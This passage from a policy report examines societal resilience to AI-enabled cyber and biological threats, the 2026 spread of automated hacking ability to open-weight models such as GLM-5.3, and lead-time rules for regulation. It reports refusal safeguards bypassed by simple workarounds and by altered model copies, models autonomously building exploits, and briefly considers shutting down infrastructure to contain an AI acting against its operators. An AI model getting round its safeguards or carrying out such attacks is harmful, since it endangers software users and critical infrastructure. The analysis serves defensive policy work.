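The paper gives two American examples of overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. In both cases the restrictions were eventually narrowed or rolled back.

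Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies responded with better browsers, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense. This precedent is encouraging, but it may not hold, because the older tools left most of the work of an attack to an expert, while an open-weight model can now sometimes complete a simulated network attack by itself.

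Resilience measures also burden innocent people. Screening DNA orders, a precaution Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, delays some honest biologists. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model for AI safeguards. Both sides can support screening because it restricts a physical material, which is much harder to copy than a file.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. It can be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. Suppose that tests in January 2027 convince experts that a capability is coming, a closed model has it in January 2028, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. The buffer is then eighteen months, compared with a lag of six.

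There are two ways to gain more time to prepare. Governments and companies can delay wide access, for example by keeping the newest models closed for a while, or researchers can produce a clear forecast sooner, using better tests and trials of how much models help novices. Earlier forecasts don't restrict honest users, although a false alarm wastes money and makes people less likely to believe the next warning.

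People can also disagree about whether a buffer has begun. In 2025, Toner thought one had begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. The later laboratory trial with novices was too small to settle the question, so it was still reasonable to start work on defences in 2025. Most of these defences would also be useful against natural outbreaks.

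Commey adds that the lag between two releases is different from the time an attacker needs to switch models, and from the time it takes to mount an attack or put a defence in place. Defenders have a little longer if an attacker isn't ready on the day of a release, but they also need time to protect themselves after they gain access to a better model.

Some people argue that defenders can simply use each new frontier model against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases and should be one part of the preparation. Even when a newer model finds flaws in a hospital's software, for example, someone still has to fix them.

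She also admits that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances very quickly, governments could face several new threats at once, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. Owners of critical infrastructure might also find it extremely difficult to change how they work.

Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that act against their operators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that societies can prepare for the damage caused by emergency measures such as shutting down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. A hospital that can work without its network for three days is better prepared for such a shutdown, and also for attacks by criminals. But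 this preparation only makes a shutdown less harmful, and the shutdown still has to stop the AI system.

### If an attack comes before the defences are ready

Supporters of restriction reply, with good reason, that a single catastrophic attack may come before society has adapted. People usually adapt to a new technology by learning from accidents and crimes, but that is not an acceptable plan when one of them could be a pandemic that kills millions.

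Suppose there is a 4% chance each year of a catastrophic attack while a capability is public and the defences are unfinished. If the defences take three years and the buffer before the capability spreads lasts one, society is exposed for two years, with about an 8% chance of an attack. Delaying the spread by a year halves the exposure and reduces the chance to 4%. If an attack would kill a million people, the delay saves about 40,000 lives in expectation, which would justify a considerable burden on honest users.

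The calculation assumes that defenders keep working during the extra year. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on access may instead divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure. A government that restricts a model for a year but also postpones the defences by a year only delays the attack.

Restriction also helps less where defences are slowest. If the defences take twenty years and the buffer lasts one, the same 4% annual risk adds up to a 54% chance of an attack before they are ready. An extra year of delay lowers that only to 52%. A restriction would have to last for decades to make much difference, and by then training costs would have fallen so far that Toner's argument would apply fully. This makes it difficult to rely on nonproliferation to protect power stations whose software nobody can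 patch. Their owners would do better to disconnect the equipment from the internet or replace it.

In biology, the claim that attackers have the advantage is strongest for cures and vaccines. It is weaker for masks, clean indoor air and early detection, which people can prepare without knowing what the pathogen will be. A delay of a year or two could be enough to put many of these in place. A temporary restriction is easiest to justify in biology because the possible harm is enormous and the extra time would be useful.

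### A framework for choosing defences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a systematic way to find defences. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Harm from AI follows a chain of five stages, and people can intervene before each one. The first two interventions change the capability or its spread, and the other three are forms of adaptation.

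The table applies the chain to a criminal group that uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital, lock its records and demand a ransom.

| Stage | Type of intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops the capability | Development | The developer leaves exploit code out of the training data |
| It spreads | Diffusion | The developer gives vetted defenders access first |
| Criminals use it against the hospital | Avoidance | Police in several countries cooperate to catch such groups; the hospital takes unnecessary systems off the internet |
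| They lock the records | Defence | Staff need a second proof of identity to log in; engineers install fixes and divide the network into sections |
| Patients suffer | Remedy | The hospital restores its records from offline copies and sends urgent cases elsewhere |

Avoidance makes an attack harder to attempt or more likely to be punished. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when one does.

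The three forms of adaptation reinforce each other. Suppose criminals attempt 40 such attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success forces hospitals to cancel 1,000 operations, for a total of 4,000 a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage, the total falls to 500. To achieve the same with defence alone, hospitals would have to stop seven-eighths of the attacks that now succeed. Three moderate improvements are often easier to achieve than one near-perfect defence, though their effects won't be fully independent in practice, since the criminals who give up may be the least skilled.

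Bernardi and colleagues then describe a cycle of three steps, which the hospital could carry out like this:

1. *Identify and assess the risk.* The hospital asks a security company to try the strongest open-weight models on a copy of its own network.
2. *Identify and evaluate responses.* The testers got in through an old scanner that nobody can update. The hospital can replace it for $500,000 or put it on a separate network for $20,000. The separate network is cheaper, but doctors must still be able to see the scans.
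3. *Carry out the response and measure the result.* The hospital separates the scanner and repeats the test. It also practises restoring its records, and discovers that this takes four days instead of the one day in its plan.

The hospital then starts again, because the risk has changed. Strong open-weight models now appear every few months, so an annual review could miss two or three. Repeating only the test after each major release would take little effort and help the hospital keep up.

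Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating this cycle. The obstacles are mostly institutional. Different groups have to agree that a problem exists, organisations need money and skilled staff, and some responses require several countries to act together. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Five defences and the time they take

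The times below assume that money is available from the start. Those for equipment, monitoring and incident response are rough estimates rather than measurements.

| Defence | Who must act | Approximate time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Governments, DNA suppliers, makers of benchtop machines | About a year once a government adopts a rule; several years including the politics | Suppliers and machines that the rule does not cover |
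| Stockpiles of protective equipment | Health ministries, hospitals, manufacturers | Months if factories have spare capacity; one to three years for a large reserve | Governments neglect stockpiles between emergencies |
| Disease monitoring | Health agencies, laboratories, water companies | Months for a pilot; two to five years for a national system | An alarm is useless if nobody acts on it |
| Patching | Software makers, then every owner | Days or weeks for software that updates itself; years for some industrial equipment | Owners who can't or don't install fixes |
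| Incident response | Hospitals, utilities, governments | Weeks to write a plan; six months to a year to train people and practise | Plans that nobody has tried |

*DNA screening* has advanced furthest in policy. Many suppliers already check orders and customers voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes as a supplier who wants binding rules, because companies that skip the checks can win business from those that do them. This complaint is partly commercial, but it also explains why voluntary screening leaves gaps.

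On 5 November 2026, the US government made screening of synthetic DNA orders a requirement for research it funds. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, who must verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it won't be fully in force until October 2027, nearly four years after an executive order by President Biden included rules on DNA screening.

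The biosecurity experts whom 王 quotes welcome the policy but see several gaps. It covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers or the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must do much of the work but has no assurance of enough money.

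NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the policy workable and says Congress could extend it to all buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to require all suppliers to screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Foreign suppliers that want American customers might then adopt the same checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this market pressure to spread screening abroad without a treaty.

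DNA screening also has to keep up with AI tools that can disguise dangerous sequences. A US standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 from checking what a sequence looks like to checking what it does. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance for suppliers on how to meet the standard had not appeared.

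*Protective equipment* works against any airborne pathogen, including one that no screening system would detect. If a reusable respirator costs $40, equipping ten million essential workers would cost $400 million. Those workers could keep hospitals, power and food supplies running while scientists develop a vaccine. A stockpile looks wasteful until someone needs it, so the main difficulty is political.

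Disease monitoring makes every later response more effective. If infections double every four days, an outbreak detected two weeks sooner will have infected only about one-eleventh as many people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists AI-assisted monitoring among its priorities for defence, together with early access to frontier models for qualified defenders. But better analysis won't help much in places where nobody collects samples.

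*Patching* is a race between the people who fix a flaw and the people who exploit it. Suppose attackers take an average of 30 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw and defenders take an average of 10 days to fix it. If each side has a constant chance of succeeding each day, attackers win 25% of the time. That share stays the same if AI makes both sides four times faster, but rises to 57% if AI makes only the attackers four times faster.

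*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which uses a more detailed model, also finds that when attackers and defenders speed up equally, everything mainly happens sooner, so merely matching the attackers may not reduce how often they succeed. When only attackers used AI, the rate of exploitation rose more than their speed did. Defenders therefore have to speed up the slowest part of their work. Several large repair efforts in 2026 confirmed that this is often testing and installing a fix rather than finding the flaw.

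*Incident response* is the quickest of the five to start, since a hospital can write down this week whom to call and which systems to disconnect. Governments also need to communicate about attacks that cross borders. Chan suggests that the United States and China share information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up an emergency channel in case a third party makes an attack look as if it came from one of them.

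### The state of these efforts in 2026

Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Most of the measures they list come from experience with threats that didn't involve AI, and there is little concrete evidence of how well they would work against threats that do. The lack of evidence is more worrying for response plans that assume attackers are human and need rest than for respirators, which work the same way whoever designed the virus.

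Strengthening one organisation may also achieve little if the others it depends on are weak. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups could fail if its electricity supplier or laboratory has none. Exercises that include several organisations are more likely to reveal these weaknesses than separate audits.

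*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring, before a crisis, how well a society could cope with one. Such measurements could show a government where to spend first, but a high score would still be a prediction until an exercise or a real attack tested it.

Funding is another problem, because everyone benefits when a company makes an attack less likely to spread, so each company has a reason to leave the cost to others. Bengio and colleagues say that governments can respond with subsidies, purchasing rules, liability or guaranteed purchases of products such as new vaccines. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to AI resilience and other causes. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

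Climate policy offers a rough comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change rather than limiting it. The right share for AI may differ, but a government that spends heavily on chip controls and almost nothing on preparing hospitals and water companies is relying on the controls to last.

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies, legislatures and companies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restrictions also seem fair, since they fall on the companies that create the risk. Lawfare argues that the US government should use the period after the Mythos dispute to hire technical staff, build resilience and standardise its tests of open models. Hiring is a sensible first step because the other two tasks require technical staff.

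## The spread of automated hacking ability from April to October 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic judged one of its models too good at hacking for general release. By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that did almost as well on an important test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The estimate that hacking ability spreads in four to seven months held up. Predictions about the harm are harder to judge because, although attacks rose sharply in October, the attackers' models that investigators could identify were mostly cheaper and weaker than these two.

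### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It had also combined several into a single attack.

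An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner forbids. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on both skills. It estimated that in building exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal, partly because several tests had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

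The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in free use, and people who search much harder will find more flaws with any good model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably that it judged severity better and usually raised fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check its reports.

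*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of the predictions from that week. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers with such a model to find unknown flaws in almost all software, and predicted chaos. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. None of these predictions gave a measure of harm that anyone could check later. By June, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin described himself as "50/50" on that question.

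Two other predictions are easier to check. On 28 April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would exploit more flaws that were known but not yet patched. Epoch AI predicted that if Mythos's abilities became widely available, software owners would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### What the vetted defenders found

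Glasswing's partners have found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Anthropic figures in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Kumari does not report how many they have fixed, which is the more important number. Software makers would have had to fix about 70 flaws a day to fix 10,000 before the end of August.

The partners themselves reported encouraging results. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks.

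Fixing the flaws took longer. Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that in October Microsoft issued its largest update ever, which addressed more than 1,400 flaws. Anthropic's Claude had apparently helped to find many of them. Microsoft may have learned of some only recently, but any it knew about in August stayed unpatched for weeks after attackers could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

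### A two-week delay and a free download

The comparable model was GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks. Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find software flaws. During the delay, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while Z.ai strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control the model once the weights were public.

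Two weeks from 14 August is 28 August, and later reports agree that the release was in August. The weights therefore became public about 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a gap near the lower end of the range AISI had measured for earlier models.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic require for as long as they offer their most capable hacking models. A two-week restriction gives a browser maker time to issue two weekly updates, but doesn't give a hospital time to replace an old scanner. Z.ai's announcement did at least tell defenders roughly when the restriction would end, and its test scores showed them what to expect.

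Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It said its models had found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects. Small projects without access to Glasswing could gain a lot from these scans, though they would still need people to write the fixes.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
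|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program's execution | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6: none |
| Irregular, a security research firm | Simulated attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |
| CAISI | Combined hacking benchmarks | About 4 months behind | Leading US models, including some open only to vetted users |

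The ExploitBench results are too close to rank the two models. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points. The true margin is probably wider, because repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to have the same result. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score isn't comparable with Anthropic's count of complete exploits. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the published weights, explains that Z.ai's score gives credit for partial progress and combines what the model achieved across three revisions of each task.

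GLM-5.3 was probably still behind Mythos Preview in longer attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's scenarios, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But Mythos Preview had succeeded in 29.2% of its runs on Irregular's benchmark, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded in every run of the three scenarios it completed, its overall success rate would be 3/13, or 23%. This comparison assumes that Irregular used the same scenarios for both models, which it may not have done.

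Help Net Security reports that Irregular first saw similar progress in a closed model, GPT-5.2, in December 2025. By that measure, the lag was about eight months. "Mythos-level" fairly describes GLM-5.3's exploit-building, but not its hacking ability as a whole.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and alarming results support its argument for requiring safety tests of capable open models. But it also has a commercial reason not to publicize that a free model nearly matches one of its own. In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI broadly agreed with Anthropic's findings and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time.

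Anthropic also measured how much human time the work required. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day while a researcher spent less than an hour supervising. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The researchers knew how to choose a target and recognise progress, so a novice might have needed far longer or failed.

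GLM-5.3's safeguards offered little protection. The model refused openly malicious requests, but under three simple workarounds it engaged with 64%, 92% and 100% of them. The workaround that reached 100% used a copy of the model that Anthropic had altered to weaken its refusals. Other developers published altered copies within days of the release.

### The patch gap

Glasswing and similar programmes protect people only once they install the fixes, and publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime. Firefox is open source, so a fix can appear in its public code before users receive it in an update, a delay that security specialists call the patch gap. Anyone who studies the change may be able to work out the flaw in the version people still use. Few attackers used to have the time and expertise to build an exploit before the update arrived.

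*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this by itself. The researchers gave it up to 48 hours and only the information available when each Firefox version came out. The model built working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page could lose files from their computer without clicking on anything. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in compute to build, and the fastest took 12 hours.

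That price excludes preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment and preliminary experiments. An attacker starting from scratch would have to pay for some of that preparation, but could then reuse it against later versions.

The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying to hack Chrome with GLM-5.3, but it failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro looked stronger in early benchmark results, and its weights were due in early November. The $20.40 Chrome exploit that Anthropic reported doesn't contradict GLM-5.3's failure against current versions, because it used flaws that were already known.

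The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Fixing one flaw can therefore disrupt a series of attacks, at least until somebody finds another that works in its place.

A simple calculation shows how much faster updates would help. Suppose developers publish fixes at random times, each fix reaches users in the next update, updates come every *T* days, and an attacker needs *d* days to build an exploit. If *d* is less than *T*, users are exposed for an average of (*T* − *d*)²/(2*T*) days:

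| Time between updates | Time to build an exploit | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 days | 1.8 days |
| 7 days | 12 hours | 3 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 3 hours |

Firefox and Chrome already issue weekly updates, but many other products receive them much less often. The table assumes that everyone installs an update immediately, so real exposure is longer. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This is easier for companies that don't publish their code, but Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out flaws from Windows updates too.

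### What happened in "Black October"

Security professionals gave the name "Black October" to a series of incidents, mostly in the second half of the month. The most alarming concerned PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On 20 October its maintainers announced an emergency update for two critical flaws, and released it the next day. The US National Security Agency urged website owners to install the update immediately or take their sites offline until they could. Some governments took their own sites down as a precaution.

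Defenders had found these flaws using AI. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the AI company Calif used OpenAI's leading models, while Google's security company Wiz used models of its own. Specialists had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but had never produced one. Details leaked before the fix was ready, and the first fix didn't cover older versions of PHP. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw attempts to exploit the flaws about ten hours before the official announcement, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*. The attempts eventually numbered in the millions. The episode is good evidence that AI can expose old flaws faster than volunteers can repair them, but it doesn't show that open-weight models caused the danger.

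AI's role in other incidents is even less certain. On 29 October, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Wilson writes in *What happened in Black October?* that many blame a North Korean group, but names no AI model. Some people also speculated that AI was used in an attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets. Researchers at the security company Claroty later used AI to build working exploits for the same equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6, which shows that the attackers could have used AI but doesn't establish that they did.

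The best evidence of a wider increase is a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, provide related technology or sell insurance. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* gives these figures for October:

| Company | Change in incidents |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
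| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier; severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos and Huntress | Flat on a year earlier |

Most of the firms saw a real increase, but the survey can't show how much of it resulted from models published in August. Rapid7 described its 41% increase as a year-long climb, and steady growth of 3% a month would produce that without any jump in October. News about PHP may also have prompted worried companies to call for help. But firms too busy to accept new clients would have recorded fewer incidents than occurred.

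### Which models the attackers used

ARTEX, a free program published in July, provides the clearest link between the attacks and open-weight models. Its AI agents look for weaknesses in a network and try to exploit them. Its developer intended it for authorised security tests. ARTEX contains no model of its own. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, it can connect to the open-weight models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, as well as to closed models such as Claude.

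The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and state hackers had used ARTEX AI agents since at least August. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which gave them access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants (separate customer accounts in the cloud).

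The FBI examined attacker-controlled ARTEX installations and found that Chinese models were the most common, particularly DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. It attributed their popularity to their balance of ability and cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards against this use. GLM models were also available to ARTEX users, but the FBI did not single out GLM-5.3.

Some of DeepSeek's Flash models are open-weight, so the attackers could have downloaded one, but they could also have used a hosted service, perhaps under somebody else's name. In a related campaign, Amazon found that attackers had stolen access keys to AI services and used them to pay for their agents' searches for more keys. A ban on publishing weights would do little to stop attackers who can reach a cheap hosted model with weak safeguards. Better account security at the companies that host models would help more.

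These attackers also gained more from speed than from new methods. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) quotes Microsoft's finding in November that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". ARTEX also does not try to hide by default, so its rapid bursts of requests stand out in network logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has noticed the same weakness in similar programs, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. Defenders who monitor their networks can use this weakness to detect attacks now, but many small organisations have nobody to do the monitoring.

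In July, Joshua Saxe had predicted something like the ARTEX attacks in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argued that no single difficult task, such as finding an unknown flaw, holds back most cybercriminals, and that they would gain more from private agents that helped with many tasks. The attacks support his claim that weaker models can be enough, though some attackers may have used hosted models instead of private ones.

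Restricting the software built around a model proved as difficult as recalling a published model. ARTEX's developer withdrew the software on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. In early November, the security company Check Point Research found 1,608 installations that anyone could reach over the internet.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter *Interconnects*, argued a few weeks before the PHP announcement that Mythos had never been as dangerous as people feared. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He concluded that if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Security incidents would have increased faster, but without a sudden change in risk.

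On 30 October, Lambert partly revised this. He still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry works with software. He also noted that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit was only one step in an attack, because a hacker would still have to get people to visit the web page.

The main problem with his argument is that GLM-5.3 came out in September, when Glasswing's partners had already been finding flaws for almost five months. Even if the release caused little harm, an equally capable model might have caused much more in April, before software makers had fixed many of those flaws. A month was also a short time to judge the effects, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice an intrusion for months. GLM-5.3 was also probably less capable than Mythos Preview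 in longer attacks.

But Lambert was right that predictions of disaster went beyond the evidence. By the end of November, the increase in attacks had strained security companies but had not caused the general infrastructure breakdown some people feared. Rapid7's count of severe incidents had not risen. If many criminals can get what they need from DeepSeek's Flash models, withholding Mythos did little to stop them, although it may have prevented rarer and more serious attacks.

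Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 a significant shift because advanced hacking ability no longer depends on a developer's permission. The company wants governments to test sufficiently capable models independently, and defenders to have strong models. Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to prepare for everyone being able to run a model like Mythos 5 at home. The evidence supports preparing for that, but it doesn't show that the months of delay were useless.

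Epoch AI's June prediction has been the most accurate so far. The patch-gap experiment confirmed that owners need to patch faster, and the October figures are consistent with a substantial increase in attacks where they don't. Chmura's prediction also looks broadly right, since ARTEX mostly automates familiar methods. However, the October figures don't separate old, unpatched flaws from other causes.

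### Observations that would settle the dispute

Little harm after August would fit two explanations. Restricting Mythos may have given defenders useful time, or the danger may have been overstated from the start. Four kinds of evidence would help to tell them apart:

1. *Repairs completed by 28 August.* If software makers had fixed most of the serious Glasswing flaws and users had installed the fixes, the head start could have prevented attacks. If most flaws were still open and attackers did little with them, the danger was probably overstated.
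2. *Tests on old software.* Researchers could run GLM-5.3 in isolation on the April and August versions of the same 100 programs. Suppose it builds exploits for 40 of the April versions but only 10 of the August ones. The repairs would then have removed most of the danger, although researchers would still have to check how many of them came from Glasswing. If it succeeds against 40 and 38, the months of restriction achieved little for these programs. If it succeeds against very few of either, the danger was smaller than people feared.
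3. *Attacks on software inside and outside Glasswing.* The table below shows how to interpret the results, assuming 20 successful attacks a month on each group before August.
4. *The models behind severe attacks.* If investigators keep finding weaker models, withholding Mythos mattered little for those attacks. If they begin to find GLM-5.3 or its successors in attacks that weaker models could not have carried out, the case for the original restriction becomes stronger.

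| Monthly attacks after August: covered software | Comparable software outside | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 40 | The head start protected the covered software |
| 22 | 22 | The danger was overstated, or attackers have not adapted yet |
| 40 | 40 | The danger was real, but the head start achieved too little |

Comparing covered software with other software could overstate Glasswing's effect, because its partners are mostly large organisations that would have patched faster anyway. Attackers who find the covered software harder to break may also move to other targets, which would make the difference look larger. The first kind of evidence would be the quickest to get, since Anthropic and its partners know which flaws they reported and software makers know when they issued the fixes.

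## Deciding when to act

If a measure takes longer to work than a capability takes to spread, work on the measure has to begin before anyone has built a model with the capability, when there is little evidence of harm. Governments can reduce this problem by starting early on preparations that require few resources and making burdensome restrictions depend on test results. Slowing the leading developers can give governments more time, but only for capabilities that no model has yet.

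### The lead-time rule

Let *D* be a measure's lead time and *L* the lag from a capability's first appearance to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. If *D* is longer than *L*, the government must start work on the measure at least *D* − *L* before the capability first appears to have it ready by that release. If *D* is shorter, the government can wait until *L* − *D* after the capability appears.

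A new law in Illinois shows how early that can be. The governor signed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but requires annual audits only from 1 January 2028, which gives developers time to build compliance programmes. The audit requirement therefore starts about 18 months after the signing. If a hacking capability spreads four to seven months after it first appears, legislators who wanted such audits in place before it spread would have to pass the law 11 to 14 months before it first appeared. The Illinois audits will begin in time only for capabilities that first appear after about June to September 2027.

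The law also requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A duty that applies as soon as the law takes effect has a lead time of only six months.

Regulators can act even faster when they already have the powers they need. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and, as a last resort, order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. If the Commission needed three months to use these powers, it could wait to start until after a capability first appeared. But the AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, two years before the Commission could use them.

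| Measure | Lead time | Latest start if the lag is 4 months | Latest start if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law like the EU's, with enforcement powers | 24 months | 20 months before first appearance | 17 months before |
| Audits like those in Illinois | 18 months | 14 months before | 11 months before |
| Duties that apply when the Illinois law takes effect | 6 months | 2 months before | 1 month after |
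| Commission order under existing powers | 3 months (assumed) | 1 month after | 4 months after |

These lead times exclude the months or years a legislature needs to draft and pass a law.

The deadline changes with the lag. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* puts the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025. With that lag, an 18-month measure would have had to start only 8 to 12 months ahead. The lag may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of nine months if tighter chip-rental rules and measures against distillation hold Chinese developers back. Controls that lengthen the lag give slower measures more time.

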